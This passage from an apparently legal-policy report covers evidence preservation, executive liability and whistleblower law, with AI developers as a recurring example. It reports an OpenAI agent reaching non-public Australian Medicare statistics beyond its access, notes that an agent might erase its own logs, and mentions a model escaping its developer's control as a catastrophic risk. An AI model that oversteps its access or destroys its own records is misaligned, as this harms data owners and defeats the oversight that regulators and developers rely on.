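5. Send a written notice to contractors, test laboratories and cloud providers, and ask them to confirm that they have acted on it. A request to preserve files also leaves less room for an employee to ask for the opposite.
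6. Apply the hold to new documents, including drafts, and keep them on the company's systems.
7. Record who received the notice and when, and repeat it as new people join the work.

A legal hold that covers everything forever would be expensive and make relevant records harder to find. Lawyers can narrow it once they understand the issue, provided they record their reasons.

### What AI developers need to keep

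A frontier developer's most important evidence may be the output of tests that no one outside the company saw.

| Record | What it can establish | Why it is hard to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation logs, with prompts, outputs, scores and test settings | Whether a model could do what the company told a government it could or could not do | Teams may save the final score and discard the raw outputs |
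| Agent transcripts, which list each step an AI agent took | Which outside systems an agent reached, and when | They are very large and may contain other people's data |
| Model versions, with their instructions and safeguards | Whether an outsider can repeat the test and get the same result | Developers replace models often, and a dangerous model needs strong security for as long as it exists |
| Risk memos, drafts and chat messages | What managers knew and how seriously they took it | They are scattered across many accounts, and some may be protected by attorney-client privilege |

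Logs, transcripts and memos are clearly records under § 1519. The status of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, is less certain, although a file on a disk is much closer to a document than the fish that the Supreme Court held to be outside the statute in Yates v. United States. Developers should store transcripts where AI agents cannot alter them, because an agent that erases its own log destroys evidence even though it has no criminal intent.

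A developer could reasonably expect a federal investigation as soon as it learns that its agent has entered someone else's computer system in the United States, but it may learn this late. An OpenAI model gained access to non-public Australian Medicare statistics on June 18, 2026, and the company discovered this in August, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). If OpenAI had deleted transcripts after 30 days, this one would have been gone before anyone looked for it. The agency's records might not have made up for the loss, since Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, accepted at an Australian parliamentary hearing on October 6 that the breach might have gone undiscovered if the company had not reported it.

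Kwon also told the hearing that OpenAI was reviewing its agents' testing as far back as November 2025. The week before, the company had said that its wider review was using its models to search about 50 petabytes of data for possible incidents, with around 7,000 dedicated processors and at a cost of more than $500,000 a day (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026). Storing that much data would cost around $1 million a month at about two cents per gigabyte, a common list price for cloud storage, which is about the cost of two days of searching. Storage cost is therefore a poor reason to delete agent transcripts within weeks.

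Privacy is a better reason to delete some data. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case. OpenAI objected that this conflicted with its privacy commitments to users. Its obligation to keep new conversations ended that September. Privacy is a much weaker objection to keeping records of internal tests, which usually involve no customers.

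AI laws require only limited retention. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, lets a frontier developer redact sensitive details from the safety documents it must publish, but requires it to keep the unredacted information for five years. This requirement doesn't cover raw logs that were never part of those documents. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, to keep automatic logs for at least six months and technical documentation for ten years. These duties don't apply to a general-purpose model merely because it is powerful.

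New York's legislature passed a stricter rule in June 2025, in the first version of its RAISE Act. It would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to replicate them, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. Lawmakers later reworked the act to follow California's more closely. The original rule would have addressed developers' failure to log tests, which obstruction law doesn't cover because there are no records to destroy.

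## Establishing which executives answer for what the regulator was told

Company records can show who knew about a hazard, but an executive's liability does not always depend on knowledge. When a company has misinformed its regulator, American law can hold an individual liable in three ways. Prosecutors can prove that the person lied or joined in the deceit. Under a few statutes, mainly in food and drug law, they can convict an executive who had the power to prevent a violation and did not. Where a law requires an officer to certify a report, signing an inaccurate one can count as making a false statement.

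### Proving that the person took part

Sections 1001 and 371 cover people as well as companies, but a case against a person is harder to prove. A company is liable for what any of its employees do on its behalf. To convict an executive, prosecutors must prove that the executive personally knew a statement was false or knowingly joined a plan to deceive. Running the department that wrote the statement or signing it in good faith is not enough.

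Courts treat an executive's deliberate ignorance as knowledge if the executive believed that a fact was very probably true and took active steps to avoid confirming it. David Geisen, an engineering manager at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, stood trial for concealing the state of the reactor lid from the NRC. The judge told jurors that they could infer knowledge from deliberate ignorance. The jury convicted him in 2007 on three of five counts, and the Sixth Circuit later upheld the instruction. The doctrine does not cover an executive who was merely careless or never thought to ask.

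### The responsible corporate officer rule

Food and drug law does cover careless executives, under a rule that began with the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Joseph Dotterweich was president of a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and resold them under its own label. After it shipped adulterated and misbranded drugs, a jury convicted him but could not agree about the company. The Court restored his conviction by five votes to four. It reasoned that a company can act only through people, and that Congress had chosen to put the risk on those who could at least inform themselves rather than on a helpless public. It declined to define which employees had a "responsible relation" to a violation, leaving that to prosecutors, judges and juries.

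The leading decision, the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Park* (1975), concerned John Park, the head of a much larger business. His supermarket chain, Acme Markets, had about 36,000 employees. In 1970 the FDA wrote to him about unsanitary conditions at the company's Philadelphia warehouse, and in late 1971 inspectors found rodents throughout its Baltimore warehouse. Park said he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates". The jury convicted him anyway, and the judge fined him $50 on each of five counts.

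The Supreme Court upheld the conviction, holding that officers must look for violations, correct them and, above all, set up measures to prevent them. Prosecutors have to show that the officer's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation, and that he failed to do so. An officer may argue that he was powerless, since the law does not demand what is "objectively impossible". If he produces evidence that he was, prosecutors must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that he had the power. The 1970 letter hurt Park because it showed that he had reason to distrust his system of delegation well before the Baltimore inspection.

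Jack DeCoster, who owned the Iowa egg producer Quality Egg, and his son Peter, its chief operating officer, both went to prison. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit's decision in *United States v. Austin DeCoster* (2016), health officials estimated that contaminated eggs made about 56,000 Americans ill in 2010. The DeCosters pleaded guilty to misdemeanors but said they had not known the eggs were contaminated. The judge sentenced each to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine. They appealed, arguing that the Constitution does not allow prison for a crime in which they had done nothing wrong themselves.

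The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit (2016) rejected the argument by two votes to one, reasoning that officers answer for their own failure to prevent a violation, not for the acts of subordinates. But the judges' separate opinions limit the ruling's reach. Judge Raymond Gruender agreed with the result only because the trial judge had found the DeCosters negligent, and he thought that imprisoning someone for his position alone would raise serious constitutional concerns. Judge Arlen Beam dissented, noting the government's concession that it had found nobody at the company who knew the eggs were contaminated. Two of the three judges were therefore unwilling to accept prison for an officer who was not at least negligent. Three judges voted for the full court to rehear the case, according to Katten's *DeCoster Rehearing Denied*, but they were outnumbered, and the Supreme Court declined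 to take it in 2017.

The rule does not extend to every federal crime, because it holds officers responsible for offenses that require no guilty mind. A company breaks food law by shipping contaminated eggs even if nobody there knew about the contamination, but lying to a regulator is a crime only if someone intended it, and an executive's job title does not prove intent. The Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act expressly let prosecutors charge responsible corporate officers, but the officer must normally have been at least negligent, and often must have acted knowingly. In a 1991 hazardous waste case, the federal appeals court in Boston overturned a company president's conviction because the trial judge had let jurors convict him without finding that he knew about the shipments.

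No federal statute creates an offense of this kind for frontier AI models, so the head of a developer whose staff hid a dangerous-capability finding would face no charge under the Park rule, however poorly he had supervised them. But officers of a company that sells AI software as a medical device are subject to food and drug law, which also makes it an offense not to file certain required reports.

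### Signed certification

After Enron and other accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 302 makes the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company certify that they have read each annual and quarterly report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood or misleading omission. They must also accept responsibility for internal controls that bring important information to them, and state that they have told the auditors about serious weaknesses in those controls and any fraud by managers. Section 906 requires a second, shorter certificate and makes it a crime to sign one knowing that the report does not comply. The maximum sentence is 10 years, or 20 if the false certification was willful.

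Prosecutors must still prove that an executive who certified false accounts knew they were false. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Several of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty and testified against him, but he maintained that subordinates had deceived him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him on all counts. The certificate does more good before a fraud than after it, because an officer who has to vouch for the controls each quarter has a reason to ask how bad news would reach him. If he never asked, his statement about the controls may be false even if he believed the accounts.

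These certificates are about a company's finances, so they cover a safety defect only if it is serious enough to affect investors. In 2015 Congress ordered NHTSA to require a senior official at a carmaker to certify the company's answers in a defect investigation. The agency missed the one-year deadline.

Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016 and to most other financial firms since 2019, assigns responsibility before anything goes wrong. Each senior manager has a regulator-approved role and a written statement of responsibilities. When the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the Financial Conduct Authority can penalize the manager if it proves that he or she did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. The original legislation put the burden of proof on managers, but the government dropped this before the regime began. Senior managers must also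 disclose information that the regulator would reasonably expect to receive, a personal version of the duty in Principle 11.

Jes Staley, the former chief executive of Barclays, was punished under such rules for a letter he had approved but not written. In 2019 the regulator asked the bank about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and Barclays replied that the two men had not been close. The regulator found that Staley had recklessly allowed a misleading statement to go out. In June 2025 a tribunal upheld his ban from senior financial jobs but reduced his fine from £1.8 million to £1.1 million. An American prosecutor would have needed to prove that he knew both that the letter was false and that sending it was unlawful.

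### What happened to the people involved

The table leaves out Mark Forkner, the Boeing pilot whom a jury acquitted, and General Motors, where prosecutors charged no one.

| Who | Position | Offense | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oliver Schmidt | Former head of Volkswagen's environmental office in Michigan | Conspiracy and a Clean Air Act violation | 7 years (2017) |
| James Liang | Volkswagen engineer | Conspiracy | 40 months (2017) |
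| Four former Volkswagen managers | Among them the heads of diesel development and drive train electronics | Fraud, in Germany | 4½ years; 2 years 7 months; suspended terms of 15 and 10 months (2025); all appealed |
| Rupert Stadler | Former head of Audi | Fraud, in Germany | 21 months suspended and €1.1 million (2023); final |
| Charley Loh | Chief executive of Gree USA | Conspiracy and failure to report | 40 months (2025); appealed |
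| Simon Chu | Chief administrative officer of Gree USA | Conspiracy and failure to report | 38 months (2025); appealed |
| Three former Takata executives | Based in Tokyo | Conspiracy and wire fraud (charged 2016) | No outcome recorded |
| David Geisen | Engineering manager at Davis-Besse | Concealment and false statements | Probation with home confinement (2008) |

Schmidt was one of the two employees who kept quiet about the software at the Traverse City meeting. Agents arrested him in Miami at the end of a vacation, and he later pleaded guilty. Most of the other people American prosecutors charged over the diesels stayed in Germany, which does not extradite its citizens to the United States.

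One of them was Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's chief executive until September 2015. German prosecutors accuse him of fraud and market manipulation, and say he knew about the software well before the EPA's announcement. Winterkorn says he learned of it only shortly beforehand. His German trial opened in September 2024 and stopped within days because he had an accident. In July 2025 the court in Braunschweig provisionally ended the proceedings on health grounds but could resume them, according to The Independent's *German court suspends diesel scandal trial of former Volkswagen CEO Winterkorn*. On November 24, 2026, dpa-AFX's *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess* reported that it was still uncertain whether he would ever stand trial.

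On that day the court opened its fifth Volkswagen fraud trial, with six defendants and hearings scheduled until December 2028. Companies cannot be guilty of a crime under German law, so prosecutors there have pursued many more individuals. AWP's *Dritter Prozess im VW-Dieselskandal mit fünf Angeklagten*, published when the third trial opened, reports that 31 other defendants were still awaiting trial after the first verdict in May 2025. Many of these cases will never reach a verdict. dpa's *Prozess zum VW-Dieselskandal verzögert* reports that prosecutors dropped proceedings against eight of the eleven suspects in the fourth trial in exchange for payments. The four managers convicted in 2025 describe themselves as scapegoats.

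The German cases concern deceived car buyers more than deceived regulators. Prosecutors in the fifth trial accuse managers, among other things, of knowing about the software and failing to stop the cars from being made and sold. Like the Park rule, this charge punishes inaction, but it requires that the managers knew.

Gree executives Loh and Chu are the clearest example of corporate leaders going to prison for not reporting a hazard to a regulator. The consumer product law requires directors and officers, as well as companies, to report hazards. Since 2008, prosecutors have been able to charge an officer who "knowingly and willfully authorizes, orders, or performs" a violation (Jones Day, *Landmark Enforcement Under US CPSA Leads to Sentencing of Corporate Executives*, 2025). Loh and Chu knew they had to report the dehumidifier fires immediately but kept selling the dehumidifiers for at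 least six months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Corporate Executives Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure to Report*.

The jury convicted Loh and Chu in 2023 but acquitted them of wire fraud, MyNewsLA reported. Forkner's prosecution had also failed on that charge. The judge rejected both the government's request for sentences of up to 10 years and the defense's request for probation, according to Courthouse News. Cooley's *First Ever Sentencing of Corporate Executives for Failure to Report* (2025) reports that both men appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Loh and Chu were part owners who dealt with the complaints themselves, so their knowledge was much easier to prove than that of a chief executive several layers above the engineers.

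The prosecution of three former Takata executives has stalled. A grand jury indicted Shinichi Tanaka, Hideo Nakajima and Tsuneo Chikaraishi in December 2016, each on one count of conspiracy and five counts of wire fraud, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Takata Corporation Agrees to Plead Guilty*. *U.S. Indicts 3 Former Takata Execs for Conspiracy in Airbag Scandal*, from the trade publisher Gardner Business Media, predicted that Japan would probably not extradite them. The department's case page, *United States v. Tanaka et al. (Takata Corporation)*, last updated in September 2023, still lists them as indicted and gives no result.

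General Motors dismissed 15 employees after an internal inquiry in 2014. No individual was charged, which is easier to understand given that GM's procedures had made no one person responsible for reporting the defect. The switch engineer's best-known denial came in a private lawsuit, not in a statement to NHTSA. Prosecutors could use the actions of many people to show a scheme by the company, but a case against any one of them required proof of that person's own intent.

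### How often prosecutors charge individuals

GM's result was more typical than Volkswagen's. In *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015), law professor Brandon Garrett counted 306 federal deferred and non-prosecution agreements from 2001 to 2014. Prosecutors charged officers or employees in 104 of those cases (34 percent), for a total of 414 people, mostly middle managers.

These figures cover every kind of corporate crime, including bribery and tax fraud, and leave out companies that pleaded guilty, so they are only a rough guide to safety cases. They also end before September 2015, when the Justice Department told prosecutors to give companies no credit for cooperation unless they identified the individuals involved. That policy should have raised the rate, but a company can only identify the people its investigators find, and those investigators work for its leadership. Divided knowledge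 and foreign residence, which protected executives at GM and Takata, are obstacles however willing the company is to help.

### Whether officers should answer without proof of knowledge

Supporters of the Park rule argue that it removes the legal advantage of not knowing about a problem. Under ordinary criminal law, an executive who never hears about a failed test is safer than one who does, and subordinates quickly learn what their superiors would prefer not to hear. An officer who is liable either way has a reason to look for problems. The Eighth Circuit also quoted an older decision, which reasoned that contaminated food can injure many people and that requiring proof of guilty knowledge could make the law almost impossible to enforce.

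The rule can also apply to misleading claims about safety. In 2007 three executives of Purdue Frederick, the company behind the opioid OxyContin, pleaded guilty as responsible officers after the company admitted that staff had understated the drug's risk of addiction. The executives did not admit knowing that staff had done so, and they agreed to pay a total of $34.5 million.

Critics answer that punishing people who did nothing wrong is unjust even if it is useful. Justice Frank Murphy, dissenting in Dotterweich, wrote that guilt is personal and that only Congress can extend it to people who neither took part in an act nor knew of it. The Cato Institute (2015), a libertarian research group, supported the DeCosters on similar grounds and warned that every executive could reasonably fear prison for acts they could not control. In 1948 the Senate voted to limit the criminal penalties to willful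 or grossly negligent violations, but House and Senate negotiators removed the change.

The executives in the leading cases had some warning of the problem and were not blameless. Park had been warned about another warehouse. The DeCosters had seen positive salmonella tests at their Iowa farms since 2006 but had tested the eggs only once before July 2010. This pattern weakens the objection that the rule punishes innocent people, but it partly reflects prosecutors' restraint in choosing whom to charge, which is a poor safeguard. The FDA once instructed its staff to pursue only executives who knew of a violation and took part in it, but it later removed that condition from its guidance.

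The objection about paperwork is more troubling. Quality Egg had written plans for preventing salmonella, but inspectors found almost no records that anyone had carried them out. An officer worried about prosecution can commission more plans, training modules and sign-off sheets without learning anything about conditions in the barns. Strict liability also does not entirely remove the benefit of ignorance. The most damaging evidence against Park was a letter addressed to him, so an executive still has some reason to keep written warnings out of his files.

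A negligence standard, such as Gruender's or the British one, answers most of these objections. It punishes an officer who ignored warnings or set up a system that would never bring them to him, but not one who took sensible precautions that failed. It also suits a new industry better. Any food executive knows that a warehouse should not have rats, but researchers still disagree about what makes an AI model safe enough to release, so an officer could not know in advance what he had to prevent. The duty to file a complete incident report on time is much clearer, so lawmakers could reasonably start by making a named officer answer for that.

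### Officer signatures in AI law

None of the main AI laws now in force requires a senior officer to sign a statement about the risks of a frontier model. California's SB 53 places its duties on the developer as a company, and New York's RAISE Act broadly follows it. The European Union's AI Act requires a signed declaration of conformity for high-risk systems, with the signer's name and position, but the signer need not be an executive, and the Act requires no equivalent for general-purpose models. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would require developers to submit advanced models for federal testing, but as introduced it did not call for an officer's certificate.

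The proposal that came closest to becoming law was California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign an annual statement to the state attorney general about the harms the company's models could cause and the risk that its safety measures would fail. An earlier draft put such statements under penalty of perjury, but legislators removed that provision after the industry objected.

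SB 1047's statement would have been harder to enforce than a Sarbanes-Oxley certificate because it mixed facts with predictions. An officer who certifies that a model is unlikely to help build a biological weapon is giving an opinion, and prosecutors could rarely prove that he did not believe it. A better certificate would cover facts that someone can check later: that the officer has read the test results, that the submission includes every result above an agreed threshold, and that it reports any written disagreement from the staff who ran the tests. Like § 302, it should also make the officer vouch for the process that brings such findings to him. Regulators could then ask a named officer why a dangerous result had stayed with the engineers, as news of the wider MCAS range did at Boeing.

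## Protecting and paying employees who report concealment

Officers can vouch only for findings that reach them, and an employee who passes on an unfavorable finding may be fired for it. In the United States, anti-retaliation statutes let such employees recover their jobs and lost pay, and reward programs give informants a share of the penalties. No single statute covers every industry, so an employee's rights depend on the product, the employer and who receives the report.

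### How a retaliation claim works

The aviation statute, known as AIR21 after the 2000 act that created it, covers employees of airlines and, explicitly since 2020, of aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers. A claim goes through five steps:

1. The employee tells the employer or the federal government about a suspected violation of an FAA rule or another federal aviation safety law. A reasonable belief is enough, even if it turns out to be wrong.
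2. If the employer retaliates, the employee has 90 days to complain to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department.
3. OSHA investigates. The employee must show that the report contributed to the employer's decision. The employer can then win only with clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway.
4. If OSHA finds for the employee, it can order reinstatement, back pay, compensation and legal costs. The employer must reinstate the employee even while it appeals.
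5. Either side can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, then go to a review board and finally to a federal appeals court.

OSHA decides only whether the company retaliated against the employee and leaves the safety allegation to the FAA. An employee can therefore be right about the hazard and still lose the retaliation claim.

Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act works similarly but concerns fraud. It protects employees of listed companies, and of their contractors, who report securities, wire, mail or bank fraud or a breach of SEC rules. It covers reports of a hidden safety defect only if the company also deceived someone in one of these ways, usually its investors. Employees have 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, and can take the case to a jury if the department has not made a final decision within another 180 days. In Murray v. UBS Securities (2024), the Supreme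 Court held unanimously that employees need not prove that the employer meant to retaliate.

Car workers have had their own whistleblower protection since 2012. It covers reports of vehicle defects even if no one has broken a rule, which makes it broader than AIR21.

### How rewards work

Congress created the SEC's whistleblower program in 2010. A whistleblower submits a tip, anonymously if a lawyer files it, and the SEC investigates. If the case ends in sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC posts a notice and the whistleblower has 90 days to claim a share of the money. To qualify, the whistleblower must have provided original information voluntarily. By September 2024 the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people.

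The Motor Vehicle Safety Whistleblower Act of 2015 copied this model for cars. Employees and contractors of vehicle makers, parts suppliers and dealers can claim an award. If the company has an internal reporting system that protects them from retaliation, they must normally have reported the problem there first. They can skip that step if they reasonably expected retaliation or believed the company already knew.

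| Program | Threshold | Award |
|---|---|---|
| SEC | Sanctions over $1 million | 10 to 30 percent of the money collected |
| Vehicle safety | Sanctions over $1 million | 10 to 30 percent of the money collected |
| False Claims Act (fraud on government programs) | None | Usually 15 to 25 percent if the government joins the lawsuit, 25 to 30 percent if it does not |
| AIR21 and § 806 | Not applicable | No reward, only remedies for retaliation |

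Kim Gwang-ho, the engineer whose disclosures led to the case over Hyundai and Kia's late engine recalls, received the first award under NHTSA's whistleblower program in November 2021. He had worked for Hyundai in South Korea for more than 25 years and took internal documents to NHTSA in 2016. Hyundai dismissed him that year and accused him of leaking trade secrets. NHTSA paid him more than $24 million, the maximum 30 percent of what the two companies had paid up front. NHTSA did not issue final rules for the program until December 2024, more than seven years after the deadline Congress had set.

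Penalty caps also limit awards. At NHTSA's current cap for a related series of violations, the largest possible award is about $42 million. That is a lot of money for an engineer, who may nevertheless have to wait five years for an award, as Kim did, without knowing whether the case will succeed.

### What Boeing employees reported

The FAA has no reward program, so a Boeing employee who had reported the company's deception of the FAA could have sought a reward only through another agency. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay the SEC $200 million for misleading investors about the 737 MAX. An insider whose tip had led to that case could have claimed $20 million to $60 million.

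Several Boeing employees did raise safety concerns, mostly inside the company.

| Who | When | Concern | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer on the 737 MAX | December 2015 | Asked by email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor | Boeing kept the single-sensor design; a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS in both crashes |
| John Barnett, quality manager at the 787 plant in South Carolina | Complaint to OSHA in January 2017 | Metal shavings near wiring, and defective parts that had gone missing | The FAA confirmed that parts were missing; OSHA rejected his retaliation claim, and he appealed |
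| Ed Pierson, senior manager at the 737 factory | June 2018 to early 2019 | Urged managers to halt production because of exhausted workers and late parts, then wrote to the chief executive and the board | Production continued; he testified to Congress in December 2019 |
| Curtis Ewbank, cockpit systems engineer | 2019, after the second crash | Filed an internal complaint that managers had rejected, partly on cost grounds, a system for cross-checking airspeed | The complaint reached the Justice Department and the press |
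| Sam Salehpour, engineer | 2024 | Told the FAA about small gaps between sections of the 787 fuselage | The FAA opened an investigation; Boeing said its tests showed no fatigue problem |

Barnett died by suicide in March 2024, during a week of depositions. His claim, filed more than seven years earlier, was still unresolved. His family sued Boeing, which settled in 2025.

Pierson may have been right about factory conditions without having identified a cause of the crashes. Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault for the bad sensor reading in the second crash, but American and French investigators thought a bird strike was more likely. The sensor question that the engineer raised with colleagues in 2015 turned out to be the most important one, but they decided the design was acceptable.

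None of these employees reported that Boeing had misled the FAA's training group. The two pilots who knew most about the deception had taken part in it. AIR21 might not clearly have protected another employee who reported it, because prosecutors cited no regulation that required Boeing to update the group. That employee would have had to argue that Boeing's silence broke some other aviation safety law.

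### Evidence on rewards and weak claims

Employees detect a significant share of corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who had brought each one to light. Employees accounted for 17 percent, compared with 10 percent for auditors and 7 percent for the SEC. In health care, where the False Claims Act often allows rewards, the employee share was 41 percent, against 14 percent in other industries. The difference suggests that rewards encourage employees to report fraud, although health care differs from other industries in many ways. Of the employees in the study whose names were known, 82 percent said they had been fired, pushed out or given significantly different duties.

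The sample is limited to frauds that someone discovered. Like most of the later research, it also concerns deception of investors rather than safety regulators.

In *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos compared False Claims Act lawsuits in parts of the United States where court rulings were more or less favorable to whistleblowers. Where the financial incentives were stronger, people filed more lawsuits, the government joined a larger share of them, and a larger share ended in settlements. Both shares should have fallen if the money had mainly attracted weak claims, as critics of rewards worry it does.

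Rewards also seem to deter some fraud. Berger and Lee (2022) compared companies newly exposed to rewards by the SEC program with companies already covered by state reward laws, and estimated that the program reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12 to 22 percent. Wilde (2017) found that companies whose employees had filed Sarbanes-Oxley retaliation complaints reported their finances more accurately for at least the next two years. This is weaker evidence of deterrence, because a complaint often coincides with other pressure on a company, such as an SEC inquiry.

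Many claims nevertheless fail. Moberly (2007) reviewed more than 700 decisions from the first three years of § 806 and found that employees won 3.6 percent of cases at the OSHA stage and 6.5 percent of those that went to a judge. Some of the claims were surely poor, but Moberly attributed much of the failure to officials who read the statute narrowly, so these figures do not measure how many employees were wrong. The volume of tips is a separate problem, as the SEC received about 25,000 in the year to September 2024, more than half of them from two people.

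Existing law has some safeguards against abuse. The SEC can permanently bar people who repeatedly file frivolous award claims, and an employee who brings an AIR21 complaint in bad faith may have to pay up to $1,000 of the employer's legal fees. Someone who lies in either kind of filing also risks prosecution under § 1001. These rules don't punish an employee who honestly misreads a test result, and they shouldn't, because a regulator can check the result.

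### The dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements

Confidentiality agreements can deter a report before any of these protections apply. In May 2024, Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing equity they had already earned unless they signed an agreement not to criticize the company. The San Francisco Public Press reported that William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's safety staff, later told a Senate hearing that employees also could not reveal that they had signed. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he was embarrassed by the equity provision and that OpenAI had never used it. The company then released former employees from the agreements.

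That July, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's other agreements. They said the agreements had required staff to give up any whistleblower award and to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. An SEC rule bars companies from impeding reports to the SEC, and the agency has fined companies for agreements that did so. But the rule concerns possible violations of securities law, so it offers little protection to someone worried that a model could help build a weapon.

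### Whom California's SB 53 protects

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, made California the first state with whistleblower rules written for frontier AI. It protects a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A covered employee may report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act's rules on safety disclosures and incident reports. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, including weapons assistance, autonomous cyberattacks and a model escaping its developer's control.

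The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to deal with the problem. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and share the reports with officers and directors each quarter. If an employee sues over retaliation, the burden of proof is the same as under AIR21.

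California's general whistleblower law protects even employees outside this definition when they report a suspected violation of law, including a violation of SB 53, to the government, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* by LawAI, a legal research group. The narrow definition therefore matters most when no one has broken a law. LawAI notes that courts could read the definition broadly enough to include information security staff, or narrowly enough to include only part of a safety team.

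Contractors have neither protection. An earlier analysis for the California Legislature described the bill as covering them, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists their removal among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. LawAI points out that frontier developers often use contractors to test models for dangerous behavior, so the change excludes some of the people most likely to see a bad result.

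The Public Press traced the narrower definition of an employee to amendments made between September 2 and 5, 2025. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the newspaper that broader coverage could have been used unfairly against companies and exposed trade secrets. Limiting who can receive protected reports would address the concern about trade secrets more directly, and SB 53 already does this. It protects reports to officials but not to journalists, and it exempts employees' reports to the state from public records requests.

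The Public Press understates the act's protection when it describes employees as unprotected until harm has occurred, except when they predict a catastrophe. That exception is broad, because it covers any employee with reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, even if the prediction is wrong. The newspaper's comparison with aviation also overstates the protection under AIR21, which requires a suspected violation. But the act's threshold for a catastrophe is high. LawAI observes that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, and doubts that employees can judge such probabilities with confidence.

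Enforcement is the weaker part of the law. According to LawAI, the state can fine an employer only up to $10,000 for retaliation, while other violations of SB 53 carry penalties of up to $1 million. A lawsuit is a more serious threat to a large developer, but the employee has to bring it.

### The federal bill and European law

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on May 15. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors throughout the AI industry who report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. That failure need not violate any law. They could report to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or people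 inside the company.

The bill adopts AIR21's procedure and would let employees seek a jury trial if the Labor Department takes more than 180 days to decide. An employee who won would receive reinstatement and double back pay. Contracts could not waive these rights, so an exit agreement like OpenAI's could not bar a protected report. Employees would have up to six years to sue, but they would first have to complain to the Labor Department, apparently within AIR21's 90-day deadline. The bill's sponsors could prevent many lost claims by stating a longer deadline for that complaint.

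Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill offers no rewards. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so if this one does not pass by early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the next Senate will have a Democratic majority.

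Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would replace state frontier safety laws, including California's SB 53, with federal rules, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If Congress passed it without equivalent protection for employees, those who report dangers that break no law might lose the protection SB 53 gives them.

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. It protects employees, contractors, shareholders, board members and job applicants, as well as relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. Whistleblowers can report internally or to an authority, and may go public if neither acts or if the public is in imminent danger. The European Commission's AI Office has accepted anonymous reports since November 2025. Because national laws put the directive into effect, it is unclear whether it protects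 an American employee who works in California for a company that sells in Europe.

### An employee who knows of a withheld risk judgment

Suppose a developer's safety team judges that a new model has a 5 percent chance of giving serious help to someone building a biological weapon. Managers tell CAISI, the federal body that tests models, about the test scores but not about this judgment. No rule requires them to share it, and nothing they say is false or misleading. An employee wants to tell the government about the judgment.

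| Law | Whether it protects the employee |
|---|---|
| California's general law | No, because the employee does not suspect a violation |
| SB 53 | Yes, if the employee's job covers such risks and the judgment indicates a specific and substantial danger |
| New York's general law | Probably, for employees and contractors there who reasonably see a substantial and specific danger, though they must usually tell the employer first |
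| § 806 and the SEC program | Only if the company also deceived investors |
| EU directive | Only if the omission breached the AI Act or defeated its purpose |
| Federal bill, if enacted | Yes, if the company also failed to respond appropriately to the danger |

A safety researcher in California would therefore have a reasonable claim, but an engineer in another department might have no claim, and a contractor would have none. Even the researcher would have to decide whether a 5 percent chance is a "substantial" danger, a question no court has ruled on.

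Trade secret law poses another risk to employees who report concealment. A 2016 federal statute gives immunity to people who disclose trade secrets to officials in confidence, but only if they do so to report a suspected violation of law. A developer could claim that its internal risk estimates are trade secrets, so an employee whom SB 53 protects from dismissal might still have to defend a lawsuit over the disclosure.

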